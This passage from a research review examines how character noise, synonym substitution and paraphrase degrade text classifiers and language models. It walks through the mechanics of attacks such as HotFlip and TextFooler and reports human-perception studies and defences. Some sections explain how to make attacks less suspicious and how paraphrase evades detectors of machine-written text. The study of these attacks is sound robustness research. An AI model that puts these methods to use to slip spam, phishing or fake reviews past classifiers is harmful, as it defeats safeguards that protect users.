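Each cell of the design has only ten pairs per task, one annotator labelled them, and all the texts are short instructions generated by one language model. The AUROC of 0.90 has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00, so Frias's ranking of the models is uncertain. The evidence that the drift guard failed is stronger, at least for that system, because all 56 scores were far above its cutoff.

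Frias's design suggests a different way to look at the averages for the five levels. Between level 2 and level 4, embedding similarity falls from 0.934 to 0.815, and ROUGE-L falls from 0.753 to 0.600. The level 4 texts invert the original meaning, but they also share fewer words with the originals, so the lower similarity could come from the wording alone. Testing whether embedding similarity responds to the inverted meaning would require comparing level 2 and level 4 texts that have the same ROUGE-L score.

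Cao's results point the same way with a larger and more varied set of sentences. They come from a standard collection in which people had rated how similar the two sentences of each pair are, on a scale that Cao converted to run from 0 to 1. Cao added a negated copy of the first sentence and checked whether the models put it closer than the original partner:

| Similarity of the pair according to people | How often the models rated the negated copy as closer |
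| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 (different topics or little in common) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly the same meaning) | 23% |

The models thus treat a negated sentence much like a rough equivalent of the original. In the bottom row they were right in 77% of cases, far better than the near-total failure in Frias's mismatched comparison, probably because the paraphrases in Cao's collection tend to keep many of the original words, as the polar bear sentence does, whereas Frias's kept almost none.

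Cao also used a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, where the model must pick the correct paraphrase out of three. Eight recent general-purpose models averaged 59%. Two older ones from the Sentence-Transformers library scored 31% and 35%, about what guessing would give. Cao didn't test the model that King and colleagues used, but it comes from the same library, and there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

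Cao found that the vectors contain information about negation, though it has little influence on the cosine. The cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the vectors. Cao gave more weight to the terms that differ most between paraphrases and negations. With 200 training examples, this raised the eight models' average on the harder test from 59% to 74%. A tester who wants to measure reversals could use such a weighted similarity, but would need training examples that resemble the texts being tested. Weights learned from simple negations added only about two points on the harder test.

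### What readers notice

All the measures so far compare two texts, but a reader usually sees only one. Someone who writes a fake review or a phishing message therefore has to worry about whether the altered text looks odd on its own. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) measures this on a five-point scale, from 1 (the rater is very confident that a person wrote the text with no computer alteration) to 5 (the rater is very confident that a computer altered it).

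The study used 3,015 sentences from film reviews, about a fifth of them unaltered. Four attacks altered the rest. One, called Pruthi after its first author, makes typos, such as "gaced" for "graced". Alzantot and TextFooler swap in synonyms. TextFooler, for example, turned "american teen comedies" into "usa childish comedies". BAE replaces words with others that a language model finds likely in the context. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks. They knew that a computer had altered some of the sentences, but they saw one sentence at a time and never two versions of the same one.

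| Source of the text | Mean suspicion (1 to 5) | Mean ROUGE-L against the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered review | 2.05 | 1 |
| Alzantot | 2.23 | 0.882 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 0.922 |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 0.941 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 0.928 |

The raters were not very suspicious overall. They gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the genuine ones, and their ratings for the two synonym attacks did not quite differ significantly from those for unaltered reviews. A yes-or-no question would have hidden much of this. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the raters suspected 71% of the altered sentences but also 61% of the originals, so the first figure alone would overstate how well they detected changes.

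ROUGE-L ranks the attacks differently. Pruthi's typos left more of the wording intact than any other attack, yet the resulting texts were among the most suspicious, while Alzantot changed the most wording and aroused the least suspicion. Across individual sentences, suspicion had almost no correlation with ROUGE-L (−0.064). The correlation was hardly stronger for BERTScore (−0.094), which compares texts using word embeddings.

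Two things may make the link look weaker than it is. All four attacks make fairly light changes, with average ROUGE-L scores between 0.88 and 0.94, so the study can't show what would happen with a level 5 text, which nobody would take for a normal review. The raters also disagreed a good deal. Of the 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 got the same score from all three. On average, a rating was 0.61 points away from the median of the three, out of a possible 1.33. Three separately recruited native English speakers disagreed about as much, so careless workers are probably not the cause. In a smaller follow-up, telling the raters that most of the sentences were altered raised the average rating from 2.35 to 2.60, but the unaltered reviews still scored lowest and Pruthi and BAE still scored highest.

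Tonni and colleagues trained models to predict these ratings, which would let testers grade thousands of texts by suspicion without asking people. The best combined a language model that processed the sentence with a second model that used 322 numerical features, including the share of words changed, counts of grammatical errors and a suspicion score from GPT-4. Its predictions correlated at 0.515 with the human ratings, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The correlation was higher for typos (0.49) than for BAE (0.15), the attack that people found most suspicious. A predictor like this can help to compare large groups of texts, but it is too inaccurate to judge single ones.

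The predictions were still good enough to help an attacker. The researchers added a rule to TextFooler that rejected any version with a predicted suspicion above 2.5. They tested it on 23 sentences, chosen because the ordinary attack had produced especially suspicious versions and the rule could improve them. Raters who saw both versions side by side judged the new one more human in 18 cases. The average suspicion fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about the level of an ordinary TextFooler text.

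Raters can also see the original text and judge how much the perturbed version differs from it. Tonni and colleagues collected such ratings on a scale where 5 was the most different, and the averages were 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for customer reviews. Disagreement on the film reviews was again 0.61, even though raters had both texts in front of them. Neither scale measures whether people can read the text at all, so legibility needs a separate measure.

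Judging by the closeness ratings, some substitutions bother people more than others. TextFooler sometimes replaces part of a name, as when it changed a customer's account of importing cables "from the us and china" to "from the us and porcelain". Customer reviews with this kind of change averaged 3.12. The researchers also looked at wrong word endings and stray foreign words, which had no clear effect. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, so other factors must account for most of the difference people see between an altered review and its original.

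## What does light character noise do to a text classifier?

People can usually still understand a text with a few typos, although typos were among the changes that made Tonni and colleagues' raters most suspicious. King and colleagues' level 1 texts had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.940, which suggests that the noise changed only about 6% of the words. Noise this light can still make a classifier fail, largely because of how tokenisers handle misspelled words.

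### How one wrong letter becomes several wrong tokens

BERT, a language model that researchers have adapted for many kinds of text classification, uses a tokeniser called WordPiece. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a misspelling of "nature":

1. The tokeniser looks for the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the beginning of the word. "Nature" is itself an entry, so the correct spelling becomes a single token.
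2. "Natuee" isn't in the vocabulary. The longest entry that matches its beginning is "nat", so the tokeniser cuts there.
3. It repeats the search on the remaining letters, which gives "ue" and then "e".
4. The model looks up a vector for each of the three tokens. It learned those vectors from other words that contain the same fragments, so they have little to do with nature.

The split depends on the typo. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives these examples for "development", which is normally a single token:

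| Change | Spelling | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | development | development |
| Two letters changed | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
| One letter deleted | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| One letter inserted | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

The model then has to infer the word from the fragments and the surrounding text. The fragments do help. When *Noisy Text Data* replaced WordPiece with a tokeniser that turns every misspelled word into one "unknown" token, BERT did even worse.

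### How fast quality falls

Tao and colleagues tested random character replacements, dropped words, keyboard typos (a neighbouring key instead of the right one) and typical OCR confusions, such as "m" for "rn".

For the nine embedding models, the quality ρ was the agreement between a model's similarity scores for pairs of sentences and people's ratings of the same pairs. The full form of the fitted curve is

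$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1 - A)$$

The left side is the share of the quality on clean text that remains at noise rate ε (not a pixel budget here), and 1 − A is the share that remains however much noise is added. For the embedding models, A was about 1, so the curve reduces to e^(−kε), with k about 1.5 for dropped words and between 5.7 and 8.7 for random characters.

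At a 10% rate, this curve somewhat underestimates quality, especially for characters. Tao and colleagues measured quality of 87% to 89% for dropped words, where the curve gives 86%, and 51% to 63% for characters, where it gives 42% to 57%.

One of the nine models was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which King and colleagues used to check their five levels. Its k for character noise was 8.38, the second highest, which may be why level 1 typos noticeably lowered its similarity scores.

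The nine models reacted almost identically to dropped words, and Tao and colleagues traced this to their training. They trained eight models with different designs to give matching sentences similar vectors, which narrowed the range of k for dropped words from 2.1–9.7 to 1.41–1.57. The same training also made the models more alike on character noise, but they still differed much more than on dropped words.

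The study also covered 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much noise shifted their next-token predictions. The divergence is 0 if the predictions don't change. With 10% of the characters replaced, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. The two largest models were among the three with the biggest shifts, so their size didn't make them more robust. A varied from 0.53 to 0.75 across the language models, so their k values are hard to compare directly.

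A shift in a model's vectors or predictions doesn't always change the label, because the right label stays in place as long as it has the highest score. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the 18, on two classification tasks. When it sorted news into four topics, its accuracy was 76% both on clean text and with 20% of the characters replaced, but fell to 61% with 30% replaced. When it classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy fell from 91% on clean text to 71% with 20% replaced and 55% with 30% replaced. Guessing would give about 50%. Reviews were probably more sensitive to noise because the verdict of a one-sentence review can depend on one or two words, while many words in a news story point to its topic.

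### How much of the damage comes from the tokeniser?

In Tao and colleagues' tests, random characters changed 6 to 10 times as many tokens as dropped words did when both were applied at a rate of 10%. The ratio fell towards 4 at higher rates. The gap was smaller per edit, with one wrong character changing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one dropped word changing 1.0 to 1.7.

Models that share a tokeniser react similarly to character noise, as expected if the tokeniser matters this much. Tao and colleagues measured the spread of the models' character-noise curves around their mean. It was 14.2% across all nine embedding models, but 5.6% among those with the same tokeniser as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They also grouped the wrong characters into longer runs at a fixed noise rate, which damages fewer words. As the disturbance per token halved, the spread across the nine models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

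A more direct test is to use a model that doesn't split words into fragments. CANINE processes one character at a time, so a wrong letter changes exactly one token. It was given the same training as three models with ordinary tokenisers. With a tenth of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its quality, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were dropped instead, all four did about equally well. Avoiding fragments therefore prevented roughly a third of the loss from replaced characters.

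In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that were identical except for their tokenisers. On English with spelling and grammar mistakes, the model that processes raw bytes lost 4% of its accuracy, while the average loss was 11%. On a broader mix of English noise, which included typos, OCR errors and spacing errors, the same model lost 14%, close to the average of 15%. All the general English questions are variants of only 40 originals, so a difference of one or two points means little.

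The effect of noise depends on the kind of fragments it breaks words into, as well as the number. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 school-level arithmetic word problems. OCR-style confusions broke words into more fragments than swapped letters did, but accuracy fell only from 95% to 91%, and was 93% at twice the noise rate. With swapped letters, it fell to 79%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the OCR fragments follow patterns the model has often seen before, while the fragments from swapped letters don't.

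Broken words also make the input longer, which could itself hurt accuracy. To check this, Zhu and colleagues padded clean problems with neutral words until they had as many tokens as the noisy ones. A smaller Llama model solved 66.2% of the padded problems and 64.2% of those with keyboard typos. A two-point gap on 500 problems is weak evidence that fragmentation does harm beyond the added length, and the model did better with swapped letters (68.2%) than with padding. A regression over 4,160 examples gives stronger evidence. Fragmentation predicted which answers would turn from right to wrong, and extra length had no harmful effect once the regression accounted for fragmentation.

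### When the attacker chooses the typo

A spammer doesn't have to rely on random typos and can keep looking for one that works. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, found a fast way to do this when the attacker has full access to the classifier. Their target sorted news stories into four topics and represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the letter. Replacing the letter a with the letter b moves the 1. If J is the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) and x the character's row, the expected increase in the loss is

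$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

A single backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every letter in every position, so the attacker doesn't have to try the replacements one at a time. HotFlip then searches the most promising replacements for combinations that work well together. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the township of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

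The attack fooled the classifier on over 90% of the stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. When they counted wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence, the attack needed to change about 4% of the characters on average. The changes barely affected people's median accuracy on the same task, which fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

This classifier processed single characters rather than word fragments, so tokenisation can't be the only reason for such failures. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that one wrong letter could move a word's vector close to those of unrelated words. When "local" became "loral", for instance, its nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral".

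*Adv-BERT* (2020) compares chosen and random typos. BERT classified 92.9% of clean film reviews correctly. One typo in a random word reduced this to 86.1%, and one in the word with the largest gradient reduced it to 69.0%. With seven typos, accuracy was slightly lower for random typos (51.6%) than for chosen ones (53.0%). Tests with random noise therefore most underestimate the damage an attacker can do when the noise is lightest.

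Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, compared ten ways of altering characters without access to the model. They applied each to 20%, 50% and 80% of the words and tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table shows six of the ten. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. The toxic-comment scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance.

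| Change to the affected words | Inference, 20% of words (accuracy, %) | Inference, 80% | Toxic comments, 20% (AUROC) | Toxic comments, 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Spelled as they sound | 87 | 83 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Last letter missing | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Real typos from Wikipedia | 78 | 56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Keyboard typos | 77 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
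| Symbols between letters | 76 | 35 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Lookalike letters | 53 | 34 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The rows represent different amounts of change. A missing last letter is one edit per word, but at the highest setting symbols appear between most letters. Eger and Benz found that the damage grew roughly in line with edit distance, so part of the ranking reflects how many characters each method changes. Lookalike letters were unusually harmful even at 20%. One reason may be that RoBERTa's tokeniser splits the text at unfamiliar characters, which can make the input so long that the model loses the end of it. Typos did less harm to toxic comment classification, possibly because the training comments already contained many of them.

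### Do newer models cope better?

Light typos still lower language models' accuracy, even though the models have improved greatly since 2020. Zhu and colleagues put one wrong character into each of a tenth of the words and averaged the results over four tasks (yes-or-no questions about a passage, two kinds of common-sense question, and arithmetic). OpenAI's models answered a smaller sample of questions than Qwen3.5-9B did.

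| Model | Clean (%) | Keyboard typos (%) | Swapped letters (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning before it answers | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4, and under keyboard typos it raised the loss from 9.3 points to 14.7. Fillers such as "um" made almost no difference to the models Zhu and colleagues tested with them.

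Accuracy fell most on arithmetic. With swapped letters, Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 84.5% to 56.9% on arithmetic, but only from 87.8% to 81.2% on the yes-or-no questions. The location of the typos explains much of this difference. Among problems that four models had solved correctly, swaps made 77% of the answers wrong when they affected a number and 33% when they didn't. In another experiment, damaging the sentences needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21 points, while damaging equally long irrelevant sentences lowered it by 2.5. A passage often repeats information, but a quantity in an arithmetic problem usually appears only once.

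Some of these losses aren't failures of the model, because the edit doesn't preserve the label. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, a valid number that makes a different problem with a different correct answer. No model could recover the original from the altered text alone.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* by keeping all numbers, including those written as words, free of typos. They tested 18 models in 12 languages on inference, reading comprehension, general knowledge, arithmetic and translation. They based the typos on each language's keyboard layout and set the number of typos to 10%, 40% or 70% of the word count.

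The Qwen models' accuracy on arithmetic still fell sharply, from about 40% on clean problems to about 27% at the highest noise rate, while their inference results hardly changed at a rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can often infer the gist of a noisy text, which is enough to choose a label, but that noise disrupts multi-step reasoning. Misreading "each" or "fewer" early in an arithmetic problem can make every later step wrong.

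Typos also do more harm on the inference task than the raw accuracy suggests, because accuracy can't fall much below the 33% that guessing gives. In a comparison using one Gemma model, raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 43.2% on inference and from 53.8% to 38.8% on arithmetic. The drops are similar in size, but on inference the model lost more than half of its lead over guessing.

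Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. With 10% typos, the loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, although the Qwen models showed no such trend. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them more robust, and neither did extra worked examples in the prompt. The loss also varied by language, with the Qwen models losing 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

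A classifier that is highly accurate on clean text can still be sensitive to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting requests by what the user wants done. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but with typos its accuracy fell by nearly nine times as many percentage points as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in the letters that make up Korean syllable blocks still lowered the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

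### What the defences gain and what they cost

Correcting the spelling before the text reaches the model can recover some of the lost accuracy, but a wrong correction can do more harm than the typo. In small tests by Zhu and colleagues, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on yes-or-no questions and 13% on arithmetic. When letters were swapped, it lowered accuracy on both tasks because it often chose a real but incorrect word. Asking a small Llama model to repair the text itself recovered half the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on arithmetic. On the yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions were about.

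Simple rules can work well when the alterations follow known patterns. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, studied a classifier that detects Facebook posts begging for likes and shares. They used ten kinds of perturbation to alter every word longer than two letters in the test posts. One of their rules removes repeated separators, so "l.i.k.e" becomes "like", and another turns lookalike characters back into ordinary letters. They also built embeddings that give similarly spelled words similar vectors. FastText, their main comparison, builds a word's vector from short runs of its letters.

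| Classifier | AUROC, original posts | AUROC, altered posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with the rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText, half its training posts altered | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| FastText with the rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| Spelling-based embeddings with the rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The rules recovered three quarters of the performance FastText had lost, without reducing its performance on the original posts. However, Bhalerao and colleagues designed them for five of the ten perturbations in the test, and a spammer could switch to one the rules don't cover. The spelling-based embeddings lost the least when the posts were perturbed, but they started so low that FastText with the rules performed better on both the original and perturbed posts.

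Training on noisy text helps mainly against the same kind of noise. In Eger and Benz's tests, training on the same attack used in testing raised scores on attacked text by 12 to 20 points, depending on the task. Training on all the other attacks raised them by 4 to 10 points and lowered scores on clean inference problems by up to about two points. Against HotFlip, training on random character changes reduced the attack's success rate only from 98% to 96%. Training on changes chosen by gradient reduced it to 69%, and the classifier's error on clean text fell from 8.3% to 7.7%.

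Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with and without random character noise. Each cell shows two accuracies in per cent, the first after ordinary training and the second after noise training.

| Model and task | Clean | 10% of characters | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, news topics | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5B, film reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
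| 7B, news topics | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| 7B, film reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

They describe accuracy on clean text as essentially unchanged, but that is true of only two of the four rows. In the other two, noise training lowered accuracy at every rate up to 20% and helped only at 30%, which is hardly light noise. This loss isn't inevitable. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), typos in the training data changed three models' sentiment accuracy by less than half a point.

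Models that process characters or bytes avoid broken words, but they need many more tokens for the same text. In *TokSuite*, where each model trained on 100 billion tokens, the byte-level model covered about 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with Gemma-2's tokeniser covered 471. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-level models consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and task performance. They may also be vulnerable to deliberately chosen typos, since the classifier that HotFlip fooled was a character-level model.

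## Do synonyms and paraphrases fool classifiers without changing the meaning?

Synonyms and light paraphrase, which appear at level 2 of the five-level scale, test whether a classifier changes its answer when other words with the same meaning replace the originals. A spell-checker can repair some typos, but it can't detect synonyms, because they are spelled correctly. Some attacks of this kind have very high reported success rates, but in many of the reported successes the new words didn't mean the same as the old ones.

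### How a word-substitution attack works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs only the classifier's scores:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. If F(X) is that score for the text X, the importance of word *i* is F(X) − F(X without word *i*), with an extra term if the deletion alone changes the label.
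2. It sets aside very common words such as "the" and starts with the most important of the rest.
3. It collects up to 50 candidate replacements, namely the words whose vectors are closest to the original word's. The cosine must be at least 0.7. The vectors come from a set of embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
4. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that make the whole sentence too dissimilar by embedding similarity.
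5. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words. On longer reviews, which averaged 215 words, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing only 6.1% of the words.

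*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT, a language model, to generate replacement words that fit the rest of the sentence. This makes the result more fluent, but a word that fits may still change the meaning. For example, "good" and "terrible" both fit after "The film is".

The stopping rule makes bad replacements more likely. A word that reverses the opinion *should* change the classifier's answer, so it ends the search at least as well as a true synonym. Wrong words that pass the similarity checks will therefore be overrepresented among the successful attacks.

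### How many of the replacements are synonyms?

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined an attack called PWWS, which takes replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means "express a good opinion of", and WordNet's only other word for that sense is "commend". WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" under a different sense, "push for something". PWWS takes replacements from every sense of a word, so it may well change "recommend" to "urge".

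Of 26,600 word replacements that PWWS made in news stories, only 20% were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75% were synonyms in a wrong sense, and about 4% were different forms of the same word.

The other ways of finding candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee generated lists of 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had replaced. With the adjusted embeddings, each list contained an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word and 1.01 for a wrong sense. When BERT filled in the blank, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. These figures are probably too low, since WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute and a program decided which sense each word had. But even with ten times as many good candidates, most of each list would still be unusable.

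The later checks don't reliably remove the bad candidates. Morris and colleagues give the example of a review saying that a film's makers deliver "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is arguably correct because the new wording is no longer praise.

### What human readers made of the altered texts

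Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed that a valid attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

They then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, values they had chosen with the help of human ratings, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three collections of reviews, but the attack now rarely worked:

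| Task | Success rate of TextFooler (%) | Success rate with stricter checks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Reviews of businesses | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Inference, image captions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Inference, mixed sources | 95.1 | 14.8 |

BERT was thus much less fragile than the original figures suggested. The stricter figures probably understate its fragility, because such high thresholds also exclude many faithful rewrites. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) concluded that people can produce a substantial number of meaning-preserving substitutions that fool a classifier, with far less computation than automatic attacks need.

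Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and judged whether the opinion was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered the text. Later they saw altered texts beside their originals and rated how well the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

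| Source of the text | Right label (%) | Judged computer-altered (%) | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 88.8 | 21.4 | |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 | 2.11 |

Participants mislabelled 28% of the altered texts, but also 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Results varied widely by attack. With BAE, which also uses a language model to propose words, participants did little better than chance. With TextFooler, they labelled the altered texts about as accurately as the originals, although they thought much of the meaning had been lost. A text can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive or negative.

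Word substitutions change the correct label more easily in other tasks, such as detecting duplicate questions, where a single wrong word can turn one question into another. *AdvExpander* (2020) had people decide whether two questions were duplicates. On pairs that TextFooler had altered, their accuracy fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

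Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right label, though people found texts with more changes less clear and more suspicious. These participants were far more suspicious of TextFooler's output than the raters in Tonni and colleagues' study, who found its sentences hardly odder than genuine ones. One likely reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of the words changed.

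Word substitutions also leave traces that a program can detect. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) hid influential words one at a time and measured how far the text's vector moved. It moved almost twice as far for altered texts as for ordinary ones. When half the test texts were altered, their detector correctly classified 86% to 92% of texts for TextFooler, 76% to 87% for BERT-Attack and 90% to 97% for a character-level attack. Tuck and Verma selected altered texts that had fooled the classifier, so many of them probably have a changed meaning.

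### Filtering out the invalid examples

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a test set from which they tried to remove invalid examples. They applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including sentiment and inference. They then automatically discarded examples that failed to fool all three of the models used to create them, and word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Finally, they kept only examples that at least four out of five human annotators gave the original label.

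About 90% of the generated examples were invalid or ambiguous by this standard. The requirement to fool three models may partly explain this, since an edit that changes the correct label should change every good model's answer.

The remaining examples still lowered scores sharply. ELECTRA, another model of BERT's generation, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE, which also contains typos, distracting additions and examples written by people. Valid adversarial texts can therefore fool classifiers. The score of 41.7 doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because the examples had already fooled similar models.

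In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) replaced 10% to 90% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in sentences with synonyms. They acknowledge that heavy replacement may alter the meaning, and treat their results as a measure of how stable the sentence vectors are.

### Whole-sentence paraphrase and Brittlebench

A paraphrase can replace nearly all of a sentence's words and rearrange its grammar. One paraphrase attack in AdvGLUE, for example, uses a trained model to rewrite each sentence according to ten common sentence structures. Automatic measures can score a negation as closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase, so validity checks need a human reader or a model that can substitute for one.

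In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count an edit as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to find it is lost. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models altered questions from six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4o wrote three kinds of paraphrase, changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or both freely. Three experts scored a sample of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

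They checked more closely the four edits most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. The three experts examined 35 examples of each edit in each test. GPT-5 judged 100 of each, 2,400 in total, and found only five failures, such as a split inside "greater than", which gives a preservation rate of 99.8%.

That rate may understate the damage. GPT-5 and the experts agreed in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, most of the other 6% were probably cases where the experts saw damage that GPT-5 did not flag. A failure rate of around 6% would still be far below the rates for the word-substitution attacks, but it could explain part of a small drop in accuracy.

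The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful edit in a group, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Word-level noise | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 1.2 |

Noise hurt every model more than paraphrase did. Paraphrase lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, though GPT-5 was a clear exception. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may cope well with paraphrase, or that GPT-4o's versions were easier to process than the originals because a language model tends to write in standard phrasing. Human paraphrases could be harder. Nobody searched for wording that makes the models fail, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a determined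 attacker.

An average loss near zero can also hide many changed answers, because some questions go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Brittlebench therefore splits the variation in a model's results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P the version of its text, then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

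The first part is large when some questions are consistently easier than others, and the second is large when the model's answer to the same question depends on the version. A question that the model gets right in every version adds nothing to the second part, while one it gets right in half the versions adds the most. Across all the edits, the second part made up roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The second part includes some random variation, because each model answered each version only once.

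### Paraphrase against detectors of machine-written text

Paraphrasing can hurt a classifier much more when the label depends on style. *Modeling the Attack* tested detectors that classify news texts as written by a person or a language model. If a program rewrites a machine-written text, the correct label is still "machine", but the rewriting may remove the patterns the detector relies on.

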